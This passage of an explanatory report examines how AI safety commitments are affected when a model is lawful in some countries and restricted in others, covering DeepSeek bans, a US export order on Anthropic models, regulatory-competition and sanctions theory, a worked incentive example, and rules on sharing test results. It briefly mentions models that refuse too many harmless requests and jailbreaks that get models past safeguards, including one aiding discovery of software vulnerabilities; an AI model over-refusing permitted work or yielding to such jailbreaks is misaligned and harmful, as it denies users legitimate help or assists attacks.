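# How AI safety commitments fare when a model is legal in some countries and sanctioned in others

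## What it means for a model to be allowed in one country and restricted in another

An AI model is software that has learned from large amounts of data to produce text, code or images. Its developer can offer it to most of the world at launch, but the law on using it varies by country. A jurisdictional split occurs when a model is lawful to use or supply in some countries and restricted in others. A familiar example is the Chinese company DeepSeek. Private users in most countries may run its models, but Italy has blocked its app, and Australia, Taiwan and the US federal government bar many of their officials from using it. American models have also been restricted, in some cases by the US government.

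A split in a model's legal status matters for AI safety because safety commitments do much to keep advanced models in check. These are a developer's promises or duties to test, safeguard, report on or withhold a model. Most rest on the assumption that developers, users, outside testers and governments can deal with one another. A restriction stops some of those dealings and may also give a government something to bargain with.

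### The kinds of restriction

Strictly, a sanction is a legal penalty that limits dealings with a named person or firm. Most measures against AI models don't fit that definition, but news reports often call every restriction a sanction. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026), for example, covers both penalties on named firms and an order about what US agencies may use.

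The mildest restriction is a procurement ban, which stops public bodies from buying or using a product but leaves private use lawful. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) signed a ban on DeepSeek for federal civilian agencies in July 2026 and disclosed it in October, as Nagle noted in *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026), the ban covers new purchases, software already in place and other companies' products built on DeepSeek's models, though agencies may apply for exceptions.

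The next step is action against the app itself, which affects private users. A regulator can order the app blocked or ask app stores to remove it. In June 2025, Germany asked Apple and Google to remove DeepSeek.

Sometimes the developer restricts access, for example by geoblocking, which means refusing a service, or one feature of it, to users in certain places. Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, does not sell them in mainland China, and its programming tool Claude Code tracked whether people were using it from there, as Hale reported in *Alibaba is banning its workers from using Claude Code* (2026). A developer may withdraw from a country by choice, to obey the law at home, or to escape the law of the country it leaves, but these cases look the same to the user.

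Sanctions in the strict sense typically freeze a firm's property or forbid investment in it. In October 2026 the US State Department sanctioned five Chinese companies connected to Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom a jury had convicted of stealing AI trade secrets, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The department gave theft as its reason, not the safety of a model.

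The Entity List is the US Commerce Department's list of foreign parties to whom exports need a licence. According to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), the requirement for the firms added in November 2026 covers every item under US export rules, and officials deny applications by default. The rule limits what others may sell to a listed firm but does not forbid anyone to use the firm's products, so a listed AI developer can lose its supply of American chips while its users keep its models.

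An export control on the model itself is the most severe measure. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States". The quotation comes from *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from RUSI, a British defence and security think tank. US law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as a "deemed export". The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company shut off both models for all customers because sorting them by nationality would have been difficult.

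### How a model reaches its users

People can reach a model by several routes, and each restriction closes only some of them. A person can use the developer's own app or website. A programmer can connect other software to the model through a programming interface, which also runs on the developer's servers. If the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone with the hardware can download its trained parameters and run them, users can also run it themselves or buy access from a host, a company that runs another developer's model on its own servers. Many people also use a model without knowing it, inside a product that another organisation (a deployer) has built on it.

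| Restriction | What it closes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement ban | Every route for the public bodies it covers, provided the order extends to other companies' products | Every route for private users |
| App removal or block | The app, and sometimes the website | Programming interface, hosts, weights, most products |
| Geoblocking by the developer | App and programming interface, and products that depend on them | Published weights and the hosts that run them |
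| Property and investment sanctions | Payments to the firm and other dealings with it | Copies of the weights that people already hold |
| Entity List | No route to users; it cuts the developer's supplies | Every route |
| Export control on the model | For a closed model, every route for foreigners | Weights that are already public |

The order from weak to strong therefore describes how severely each measure affects someone, but different measures affect different parties. For an open-weight model, hardly any measure closes the last three routes to private users. Even a procurement ban that covers those routes on paper is hard to carry out, because an agency has to find out which of its suppliers' products contain the model, a problem Udinmwen raised in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (2026).

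Which safeguards apply also depends on how users get access to the model. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can watch for misuse, refuse requests, close accounts and fix a fault for all users at once. Once a user has downloaded the weights, the developer can do none of this for that copy. A third party that hosts the model can do some of these things if it chooses.

### Three footings for a safety commitment

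Some commitments are backed only by the developer's promise. A US executive order of June 2026 invites developers to show the government their most advanced models before anyone else sees them. A developer that agrees has made a voluntary commitment to pre-release testing, in which an outside body evaluates a model before launch. RUSI's commentary points out that the threshold for choosing the models is classified, and that the June directive to Anthropic was a reminder that a government can order developers to do what it has so far only asked of them.

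Restrictions can also arise from contracts. Anthropic's usage restrictions on Claude led to a dispute with the US Department of Defense over domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. In March 2026, the executive branch identified the company as a supply-chain risk and began a six-month phase-out of Claude, according to National Law Review's *Executive Branch Targets Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk* (2026). A government can therefore turn away a model developed in its own country, in this case because the developer kept a safeguard.

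Statute is the firmest of the three. Under the European Union's AI Act, the AI Office can demand information from developers of general-purpose models (Article 91) and evaluate the models itself or through independent experts (Article 92). A developer cannot refuse and still sell in the EU.

When a model is legal in some countries and restricted in others, voluntary promises, contracts and statutes are affected differently. A company may drop a voluntary promise once it loses the market that gave it a reason to keep it. Contract terms end when a ban removes the customer. A statute stays in force, but a regulator has little power over a company that has left the country, and even less over copies of the model running on other people's machines.

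### The main splits as of December 2026

The table draws on Reuters' country-by-country record of measures against DeepSeek as of January 2026, which Insurance Journal published as *Governments, Regulators Increase Scrutiny of Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek* (2026). It adds the DHS order.

| Place | Measure against DeepSeek | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | Block on the app | January 2025 |
| Australia | Ban on government devices | February 2025 |
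| Taiwan | Ban in government departments | February 2025 |
| South Korea | Halt to new downloads, which ended in late April | February 2025 |
| Germany | Request to Apple and Google to remove the app | June 2025 |
| Czech Republic | Ban in public administration | July 2025 |
| Netherlands | Ban on the app for civil servants | July 2025 |
| United States | Ban in federal civilian agencies | July 2026 |

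The US order added to narrower ones from 2025, when the Commerce Department, the Navy and New York State told their personnel not to use DeepSeek, as Farrell recounted in *Trump administration orders ban on DeepSeek in federal agencies* (2026). None of the measures in the table forbids a private person from downloading DeepSeek's weights and running them. In Russia, by contrast, President Putin told Sberbank, the country's biggest bank, in February 2025 to work with Chinese researchers on AI.

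DeepSeek does not appear to be on the Entity List. A US interagency committee approved adding it in 2025, along with the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than a hundred other Chinese firms, but the administration held off adding them to avoid friction with Beijing, as Stan reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026). DeepSeek was still off the list in October 2026 and was not among the seven companies the Commerce Department added in November.

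Other Chinese developers are on the list or have affiliates on it. One of the seven was a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). The department was concerned that advanced chips might be diverted to China. The entry does not name Alibaba itself, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) suspends until 10 January 2027 a rule that would extend listings to affiliates of listed companies. The department had already listed the developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai, in January 2025.

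American companies can still legally use Chinese models, and many do because the models are cheap. In July 2026, committees of the US House of Representatives were investigating such companies, and the government reportedly wanted to restrict corporate use, according to Cooper (2026), in *CNBC: The US wants to restrict corporate use of Chinese AI*.

Claude faces restrictions in China from both the American and Chinese sides. Anthropic refuses to serve the country, and Beijing called Claude Code a security back-door, as Constantin reported in *China and the US now warn against each other's AI* (2026). Alibaba barred its employees from using the tool, starting on 10 July.

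China has also begun to control exports of AI technology. Its Ministry of Commerce spent a month in talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to their best models, according to The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (2026), which cites Reuters. On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), or Announcement No. 48, which proposes export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Comments closed on 15 November, but a duty to register exports of the listed technologies began immediately and lasts until the final catalogue takes effect. The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers, so it does not cover open weights now in circulation. It would ban exports of, among other things, the core technology of large models trained on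 sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

The order on the American models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted less than three weeks. Access returned on 1 July, according to "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" (Lawfare, October 2026). But foreign customers had learned that they could lose a leading model overnight.

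### Why governments restrict models

The most common reason given for restrictions is access to data. DeepSeek stores users' requests and uploaded files on computers in China, and DHS argued that Chinese law gives the state wide power to access private companies' systems, so an official's prompts could become intelligence. This is a serious argument against the app, but a much weaker one against a copy of the weights on an agency's own server, which need not send anything to DeepSeek. For that case, DHS claimed separately that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", but the research it cited found flaws in the iPhone app.

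Privacy regulators have a narrower complaint, which is more about ordinary users' data than about espionage. Italy acted because it lacked information on how DeepSeek's app used personal data, and South Korea acted because DeepSeek had neglected some of the country's data-protection rules. India's finance ministry asked its staff to avoid both ChatGPT and DeepSeek because confidential documents could leak through either.

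Governments cite misuse less often as a reason to restrict a model. Virginia banned DeepSeek from state devices in 2025, citing studies in which it failed to block harmful prompts and jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model past its safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of Virginia adopted executive order banning use of Deepseek*. A disagreement over a jailbreak also led to the June order on Claude.

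Another motive is to keep a technological lead. Chinese state media present the draft controls as a way to stop core technology from leaving the country. In September 2026, three US agencies accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of training on the outputs of American models on a huge scale, though DHS did not cite this accusation in its order.

China's government says the American case stretches the idea of national security too far and that Chinese companies obey the laws of the countries they serve. Its own warning about Claude Code is much like the American warnings about DeepSeek. The reasons for a restriction matter for safety commitments because they determine what a developer could do to get it lifted. Better testing addresses a complaint about jailbreaks, but not one about a server's location or the developer's nationality.

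### Three possible effects on safety

The first possible effect is displacement, where a restriction in one place moves development, supply or use to places with less oversight. RUSI's commentary forecasts that the June order will push other countries towards open-weight models, and notes that Singapore's national programme already builds on Qwen. Evidence for displacement would be a rise in private or foreign-hosted use soon after a restriction, larger than the rise among comparable users not subject to it. The comparison is needed because Chinese models are also gaining users because of their price. It would count against displacement if people moved to a lawful model with equal or better safeguards, or carried on as before.

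Safety information may also stop crossing borders. Signs of this would include a cancelled test, a foreign researcher denied access to a model, or an incident report (a notice that a model caused or nearly caused serious harm) that never reached the people who could act on it. Evidence against it would include a government institute publishing tests of a model that its own country restricts, or a developer fixing a flaw reported from a country where the model is banned. Unsent reports leave no trace, so a fall in reporting can be seen only where there is a record from before the restriction.

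Governments may have leverage over developers' safety practices because they can grant or refuse market access. Evidence of this would be a government naming a defect, the developer fixing it, and the government then allowing access, ideally with the fix also reaching users in other countries. South Korea's halt to DeepSeek downloads ended after about two months, and Italy's competition authority closed a case in return for binding commitments about false information, so governments and developers do reach bargains, at least over privacy and consumer protection. Evidence against leverage would be developers leaving the market, or restrictions changing for reasons unrelated to developers' conduct, as when the US government kept DeepSeek off the Entity List for the sake of relations with Beijing. Governments can also use this power to weaken safeguards, for example if a developer dropped its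 usage restrictions to win back a public contract.

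## What theories of regulatory competition and sanctions predict

Scholars were debating what happens when countries regulate the same product differently long before anyone restricted an AI model. Some expect business to move towards the places with the lightest rules, and others expect the strictest large market to set the standard for everyone else. Sanctions researchers study when cutting someone off changes what they do. The regulatory theories mostly assume a market that sets conditions for entry, so their predictions change when a market shuts a model out altogether, as often happens in a jurisdictional split.

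### The race to the bottom

Regulatory arbitrage means arranging a business so that it falls under lighter rules, as a shipping company may do when it chooses where to register its ships. If enough firms do this, governments may relax their rules to keep or attract business, and neighbouring governments may respond by doing the same, which creates a race to the bottom. The argument holds only if firms can move cheaply and governments care more about losing them than about the harm the rules prevent.

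If one country bars a model on safety grounds, this theory predicts that the developer will concentrate on more lenient countries and stop funding any safety work that only the lost market demanded. It also predicts that governments elsewhere will hold back from strict rules because they see a chance to host the developer. This second effect goes further than displacement because it changes the law in other countries too.

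Much of the evidence comes from environmental policy, where the theory of a race to the bottom has a weaker record than its popularity suggests. Swire contrasted American scholars such as David Vogel, who thought competition among jurisdictions would often lead to stricter standards, with those such as Richard Revesz, who reasoned from economic assumptions that it would tend to weaken them. In *Dynamics of Regulatory Change* (2002), Vogel and his co-editor Robert Kagan wrote that nearly every scholar who had studied the race to the bottom disputed it. The essays in their volume found movement towards stricter standards, but also continuing differences between countries. Anu Bradford's *Exporting Standards* (2014) noted that firms had not moved to "pollution havens" in large numbers, though some examples of the race remain.

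### The California effect and the Brussels effect

Vogel argued for an opposite pattern, the "California effect". California has a large market and strict consumer and environmental protection rules. A manufacturer must meet those rules to sell there, and because one production line often costs less than two, it may also follow them for products it sells in states with laxer rules.

Studies of the California effect disagree. Perkins and Neumayer (2012), in *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?*, found evidence consistent with it among developing countries that export cars and car parts to places with stricter emission standards. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, studied industry spending on pollution reduction in US states between 1977 and 1994 and found "at best a minor role for California". The results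 could both be right, because a carmaker that exports to many places has a reason to build one version for all of them, while a factory's spending on pollution reduction depends mainly on local rules.

Bradford extended the idea to the world economy in *The Brussels Effect* (2012). She argues that the European Union can spread its rules without treaties or threats, because foreign companies adopt EU standards to reach its customers and then find it cheaper to apply them everywhere. Bradford calls this the de facto effect. A de jure effect follows when those companies, having paid to comply, lobby their own governments to impose the same rules on competitors that don't export.

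The effect depends on five conditions. The right-hand column of the table applies them to a ban on an AI model, a case Bradford did not discuss.

| Condition | What it requires | What a ban on the model does to it |
|---|---|---|
| Market power | A market so valuable that firms would rather adapt than lose it | Takes away the revenue that made adapting worthwhile |
| Regulatory capacity | Institutions that can write rules, enforce them and penalise breaches | Leaves the regulator little hold over a company that no longer sells there |
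| Preference for strict rules | The political will to set the highest standard | Sets no standard for the model to meet, unless the ban names one |
| Inelastic targets | Rules that apply to something that can't easily move, such as consumers | Keeps the consumers in place, but they may still reach the model through its weights or a foreign host |
| Non-divisibility | A product that costs more to split by market than to bring up to the strict standard everywhere | Leaves the developer with only the other markets to design for |

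Bradford describes an EU directive on recyclable parts and toxic metals in vehicles that changed what Korean and Japanese manufacturers did but had little effect on American carmakers, who sold almost nothing in Europe. By the same reasoning, a developer whose model is barred from the strict market has no sales there to protect, so that market's rules should have little effect on what it does.

The fourth condition explains why some rules drive activity abroad. A tax on financial transactions can push trading to another financial centre because capital is mobile. Consumers mostly stay where they are, so a company that wants to sell to them has to accept the local rules.

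A company may follow one market's rules everywhere because treating markets separately is too expensive or legally impossible. Dow Chemical brought all its production into line with the EU's chemicals law because separate product lines would have cost too much. When the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell, the whole deal ended, since two companies can't merge in one country and stay separate in another. DVDs, by contrast, carry region codes that let distributors sell different versions in different places. Similarly, a developer that runs a model on its own servers can geoblock a feature or change a filter for one country.

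Bradford's theory therefore predicts that strict conditions for market entry will spread but flat bans won't. Bradford also disagrees with the political scientist Daniel Drezner, who had argued that rival standards emerge when great powers disagree. Bradford replies that the stricter regulator's standard prevails even then, provided that all the theory's conditions hold. They don't hold between the United States and China, where many of the restrictions stop the other country's models from being sold or used at all, so Drezner's prediction seems to fit that case better.

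### Applying the Brussels effect to AI

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, tested Bradford's reasoning on the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act. They split the developer's problem into two decisions. It must first choose whether to stay in the EU. If it stays, it must choose between selling the compliant version everywhere and keeping a second, non-compliant version for other markets. In simplified form, it sells one version when

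R₁ − V₁ > R₂ − V₂ − F − D

R₁ is the revenue that the compliant version earns outside the EU, and V₁ is the running cost of compliance there. R₂ and V₂ are the same quantities for the non-compliant version. F is the fixed cost of making the non-compliant version meet other countries' rules, and D is the cost of maintaining two versions instead of one. The cost of building the compliant version doesn't appear, because a developer that stays in the EU pays it either way.

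Much depends on D, which is higher when the two versions diverge earlier in production. Siegmann and Anderljung call such early divergence "early forking". If a rule affects the training data, the developer may have to train a second model from the start. If it only requires a chatbot to identify itself as a machine, the developer can show European users a line of text. Tesla responded to European rules on driver assistance by removing some Autopilot functions in Europe through a software update, and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

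Safeguards that a developer trains into a model are therefore more likely to spread to other countries than a filter it adds afterwards. A duty to send incident reports to one country's authority is even easier to confine to that country than a filter, so the theory gives little reason to expect reporting to spread just because a large market demands it.

Siegmann and Anderljung thought a de facto effect likely for parts of the draft AI Act, including some rules on risk management and cybersecurity. They put the EU's share of the world AI market at 15% or more and cited a Commission estimate that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market would count as "high-risk", the class with the heaviest duties. By these figures, the high-risk rules would directly cover only around 1 to 3% of the world market, a small base for global influence. However, the final Act also places duties on general-purpose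 models, which developers sell to far more customers.

They were much more doubtful about prohibitions. A prohibition removes a product from the market, so it doesn't create a compliant version that the developer could sell elsewhere. At most it may damage the product's reputation abroad. They also thought the effect was less likely to reach China, because the largest Chinese technology companies mostly sold at home and those that operated abroad usually offered separate products there. Chinese open-weight models now have many foreign users, which weakens the point about selling mostly at home.

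### Whether strict rules drive developers out

Opponents of AI regulation often warn of "regulatory flight", in which strict rules push developers, researchers and investors to countries with less oversight. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), OpenAI told the US government in 2025 that "regulatory arbitrage" would have this effect. The paper also cites a survey in which 43% of British technology founders said they were considering moving their headquarters abroad.

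Abiri replies that well-designed rules needn't slow anyone down. Britain's financial regulator cut the average time to authorisation by 40% with a "sandbox" in which firms test new products under supervision. After reforms to US drug regulation, the median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9, while the number of approvals rose. Abiri adds that China, the rival in question, is less lenient than supposed. It has had binding rules for generative AI since 2023, and Baidu had to hold back its ERNIE Bot for about six months while regulators assessed it. Following a later article by Bradford, Abiri blames Europe's lag in technology more on shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules and restrictive immigration policy than on digital regulation.

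These are good reasons to doubt that regulation itself drives developers away, but most of them are analogies. Faster drug reviews show that a regulator can improve, but companies may still care where they are regulated. Firms choose whether to join a sandbox, and those that do may be better prepared than the rest. Abiri gives no count of AI developers who moved or stayed after a rule took effect. The evidence that regulation does drive developers away is no better, since it comes from founders who are only considering a move. Only data on actual relocations could settle the question.

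Abiri also says little about what a rule applies to, which determines whether moving would help a developer avoid it. The draft AI Act covered foreign companies if people in the EU used their systems' output, so a developer that moved its offices to Dubai would still have had to comply or give up its European customers. Moving makes more sense as a response to an export control, which applies to technology under the exporting country's jurisdiction wherever the customers live. The US order of June 2026 cut foreigners off from two of Anthropic's models, but a company that builds its models beyond the reach of US law could have kept serving those customers.

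Developers can also react to strict rules without moving. Siegmann and Anderljung expect some to launch products elsewhere first and in the EU later, with small firms affected most. The Commission estimated that compliance would add 6–10% to investment in a high-risk system, while a study it had commissioned estimated up to 17%. Costs of that size could plausibly delay a launch, but they are a weak reason to abandon the EU.

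We can conclude little from any of this about outright bans. Abiri defends rules that a company can satisfy, but a banned developer may have no way to comply.

### Threats and chokepoints

Drezner's work on sanctions applies more directly to exclusion. In *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003), he argued that researchers had underrated sanctions by studying mainly those that governments imposed. A target that expects to give in eventually does better to do so when threatened, before sanctions do any damage. The targets that are actually sanctioned are therefore disproportionately those that have already decided to accept the damage. For this reason, threats often achieve more than imposed sanctions, even if the economic pressure is the same.

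The theory predicts that if an AI developer changes its safety practices, it will do so while a ban is still only a threat. Once the ban is in force, the developer probably either can't or won't meet the government's demand. Bans in force are therefore a poor sample for judging how much leverage governments have, because they exclude the threats that succeeded, some of which may have left no public record.

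Drezner's earlier book, *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999), adds that governments threaten their adversaries most readily but get the least from them. Adversaries expect more disputes than allies do, so they worry more that a concession now will weaken them in the next one. A European demand to an American developer should therefore achieve more than a US demand to a Chinese developer whose own government has a stake in the outcome.

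In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explain where some of this power comes from. Global networks tend to grow around a few hubs that almost everyone has to use. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or deny others access (the "chokepoint effect"). Their examples include SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use for international payments, which cut off Iranian banks in 2012 under pressure from the United States and the EU.

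The supply of advanced chips is one such chokepoint for AI, and the Entity List is a way of using it. Large cloud providers and the two main app stores are also chokepoints. A government that controls one of them can put pressure on a developer that sells nothing in its territory, which Bradford's theory doesn't allow for. But the two effects conflict. A Chinese developer that rents American computing power leaves its supplier with some record of what it is doing, and that record stops when the supplier cuts it off. The theory therefore predicts that governments lose safety information about a developer when they use their strongest measure against it.

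Using a chokepoint also weakens later threats to use it, because the targets find substitutes. According to Abiri, Chinese firms responded to US chip controls by stockpiling chips, using cloud services to get around the controls and speeding up work on their own hardware. Published model weights offer no comparable chokepoint, since anyone who has a copy can pass it on.

### A worked example

A hypothetical developer earns 60 units of money in a strict market and 40 in a lax one. The strict market requires a safety programme that costs 12. Dropping the programme in the lax market would save 5 of that, but maintaining a second version of the model would cost 8.

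| Situation | Keeping the programme everywhere | The alternative | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both markets open, second version costs 8 | 60 + 40 − 12 = 88 | Two versions: 88 + 5 − 8 = 85 | One version |
| Both markets open, second version costs 3 | 88 | Two versions: 88 + 5 − 3 = 90 | Two versions |
| Strict market closed for good | 40 − 12 = 28 | Dropping the programme: 40 | Dropping it |
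| Strict market closed, but keeping the programme brings readmission with probability p | 28 + 60p | Dropping the programme: 40 | Keeping it if p is above 0.2 |

In the first row, the programme also applies in the lax market. People there get its protection although their government never asked for it, which is the Brussels effect on a small scale. In the second row, the programme doesn't extend to the lax market, because a second version costs less than the 5 it saves. Siegmann and Anderljung's formula gives the same results. The compliant version earns 35 in the lax market, while the other version earns 32 in the first row and 37 in the second, where it costs less to maintain.

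The developer has no reason to leave the strict market voluntarily, because it would earn 88 with that market and 40 without it. Leaving would be more profitable only if the programme cost more than 60. Doubts about regulatory flight are based on this kind of calculation.

Once the strict market closes, the programme costs 12 and earns nothing, so a developer that cares only about profit drops it in the lax market too. A ban meant to protect people in one country can therefore leave people in another less protected than before.

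The last row shows that the prospect of readmission could prevent this. The developer keeps the programme if the chance of readmission is greater than 0.2, which is the programme's cost (12) divided by the revenue the developer would regain (60). The example also gives a reason, separate from Drezner's, for threats to work better than bans. If the developer is certain to lose the market unless it adopts the programme, it has 48 at stake, the difference between 88 and 40. After closure, keeping the programme is worth 60p − 12 more than dropping it, where p is the chance of readmission. That is a gain of 18 if the chance is 0.5 and a loss of 6 if it is 0.1. If readmission comes so late that the developer can earn only half of the 60, the threshold rises from 0.2 to 0.4.

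The developer's incentive to keep the programme depends on how much the programme itself improves the odds of the strict market reopening. Suppose that market has an even chance of reopening after a diplomatic thaw, and would then admit the model with or without the programme. Keeping the programme yields 28 + 30 = 58 on average, and dropping it yields 40 + 30 = 70. The government therefore has no leverage over safety, even though the market may well reopen. To have leverage, it must set a condition that the developer can meet and give the developer good reason to believe that meeting it will end the ban. It can do this when its complaint is about a specific breach of data-protection rules, but not when the ban is based on the developer's nationality.

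A procurement ban puts less at stake. If public bodies account for 6 of the 60, and no law requires the programme for private sales, even guaranteed readmission to the public sector wouldn't cover the cost of 12. The ban might still work if private customers also stop buying.

### What the example leaves out

Concern for its reputation can lead a company to keep a programme that it would drop based on the figures above alone. Customers in the lax market may take compliance with strict rules as a sign of quality, or object to a company that treats them as second-class. Siegmann and Anderljung mention the criticism of Nestlé for making more hazardous products in some developing countries, and note that employees of AI companies have campaigned against their employers' decisions. In the second row of the table, a reputational gain of more than 2 would be enough for the company to apply the programme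 in the lax market too. After a permanent closure, the gain would have to exceed 12. A safeguard can also hurt a company's reputation if customers find that the safer model refuses too many harmless requests.

Liability works in much the same way. If the programme prevents accidents that would cost the developer more than 12 in damages in the lax market, the developer should keep it even with no prospect of readmission. This depends on whether courts can hear such claims and whether the developer has assets within their reach.

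Open weights are a more serious problem for the example, which assumes that a developer can keep two versions apart. If the developer publishes the weights of the lax market's version, which has no safeguards, that version will also reach the strict market. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) treats the rapid spread of models as a separate regulatory problem because it lets people get round safeguards. Models can also spread without the developer intending it. Meta's LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, and others soon built many new models from it.

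Finally, the example assumes that both sides are bargaining over safety. If a government objects to the developer's home state, p is close to zero however good the programme is. The developer may also not be free to bargain if its own government forbids it to share test results or sell abroad.

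## What the legal texts say about sharing test results and incident reports

Few of the laws that restrict AI models mention safety tests or incident reports. Whether a developer may send test results or incident reports to a foreign authority depends mostly on general rules about exports, data and dealings with named firms. Newer laws in the European Union, California and New York require developers to report serious incidents, and the EU law also applies to foreign companies that supply the EU. A developer can therefore be required to report an incident in one country but need permission from another before doing so.

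### The US order against DeepSeek

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ban on DeepSeek, Exclusion and Removal Order #2026-01, is based on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The act set up a council that reviews suppliers who may endanger government systems and makes recommendations about them. DHS then decides for civilian agencies, the Department of Defense for defence agencies and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence agencies, according to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025). A supplier has 30 days to answer a recommendation against it, and the council may tell the supplier what changes would get the recommendation withdrawn. The statute therefore lets the two sides bargain over security before an order takes effect, which is when threats should work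 best according to Drezner's theory.

Orders under the act bind contractors as well as agencies, and they cover cloud services and any product with "embedded or incidental information technology", according to Mayer Brown (2026). The DeepSeek order also covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", which seems to include products that run on a copy of the weights and never connect to DeepSeek. The order does not cover agencies' national security systems, according to Bot Mutiny, but a law of December 2025 had already dealt with DeepSeek on the intelligence agencies' systems.

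These restrictions cover what agencies buy and run, so DeepSeek may still send an evaluation or an incident report to a US agency, and the agency may read it. The restrictions could affect testing, however, because an evaluator has to run the model. CAISI, the US government's model-testing body, is part of the Commerce Department, a civilian agency. A literal reading of the order would require CAISI to remove DeepSeek's weights from its machines unless it obtained an exception.

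An exception needs a "compelling justification", and testing a foreign model for security risks ought to qualify. Reports differ on the deadline for applying. Bot Mutiny reports that agencies had to apply within 60 days of the order, while Johnson (2026), in *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, reports that they must apply 60 days in advance. *DHS Order Extends DeepSeek Restrictions to Third-Party Products* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the order's cover gives 24 July as its release date. If the 60 days ran from then, they ended on 22 September, four weeks before the public notice appeared. An agency that had its copy in July could have met that deadline, but an outside laboratory under a federal contract might not have known about it.

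Legislators can avoid this problem with a single clause that allows exceptions. According to ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws, a US measure that bars DeepSeek from intelligence systems allows exceptions for national security and research if agencies reduce the risks.

### US export controls

The Export Administration Regulations cover goods, software and "technology", which means information needed to develop, produce or use an item. Sending technology abroad is an export. Under the deemed-export rule, letting a foreign national in the United States read a document or hear an explanation can also count as an export.

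US export regulations don't cover published information, with some exceptions, notably for some encryption software. A company publishes something when it makes it available to the public without limits on further distribution, for example on an open website or at a conference. Sending a manuscript to foreign reviewers also counts if the authors intend to make it public. A safety report that a developer has posted online can therefore go to any foreign authority. The exemption is also why the regulations generally don't cover open weights.

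It doesn't cover a report that a developer gives to one foreign institute in confidence, however harmless the contents. But such a report is subject to the technology rules only if it contains technology. A benchmark score, or a finding that a model gives dangerous advice, doesn't show anyone how to build the model, though a description of the training method that caused the behaviour might. Even then, whether the developer needs a licence depends on how the regulations classify the information, where it is going and who will receive it.

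The Commerce Department can also require one company to get a licence for a particular export, without changing the general rules, by sending it what lawyers call an "is informed" letter. eCFR's *Part 744—Control Policy*, the official text of the relevant rules, contains several clauses that allow this. Under those on nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons, officials must see an unacceptable risk that someone will use the item for such weapons or divert it to them. They may give notice orally and follow it in writing within two working days. The company must then stop the export, even if it is already in transit, until it has a licence.

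The weapons clauses list factors for deciding on a licence, including the recipient's assurances against misuse and any existing contract, but not safety testing. The lists aren't exhaustive, so officials could consider safety testing, but a developer can't count on it. The usual licence exceptions don't apply under the missile, chemical and biological clauses.

The June 2026 directive to Anthropic was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Because it was addressed to a single company, the directive resembles an "is informed" letter. But the weapons clauses fit it poorly, because the government was worried about a jailbreak that could help people find software vulnerabilities. Other clauses in Part 744, on military and intelligence uses, may fit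 better.

The directive also departed from the usual view of remote access. Since 2009, the Commerce Department has advised that a company doesn't export anything merely by selling computing capacity over the internet. Customers who query a model on an American server receive its answers but not the model itself. Greenberg Traurig nevertheless told companies to check every tool that might pass a foreign employee's request to the two Claude models, because indirect use could count as a deemed export. An order against access by "any foreign national" covers testers at foreign safety institutes as well as paying customers.

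### Sanctions on named firms

In October 2026, the United States sanctioned five companies connected to Linwei Ding under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022. Mr. Sanctions' *October 19, 2026* (2026), which reproduces the official entries, shows that at least three are Beijing partnerships, two of them venture capital funds known as Miracle Plus. The sanctions block the partnerships' property and forbid all transactions with them except imports of goods. They also stop bank transfers under US jurisdiction and significant American investment.

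Investment funds have few safety tests to share, so sanctioning them probably has little immediate effect on safety information. Blocking sanctions normally extend to companies at least half owned by a sanctioned party, but a start-up fund rarely owns that much of an AI developer.

The same sanctions would do more damage if imposed on a developer, because an American laboratory couldn't accept payment to test the developer's model or sign a testing contract with it. US sanctions law has a long-standing exemption for informational materials, which the Treasury reads as covering finished works but not works made to order. The 2022 act takes its blocking power from the statute that contains this exemption, so an American could probably receive a finished evaluation from the sanctioned developer but couldn't agree to produce a new one for it. The Treasury can also issue general licences, which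 permit a class of otherwise forbidden dealings, and it issued some alongside the October sanctions.

### China's draft export catalogue

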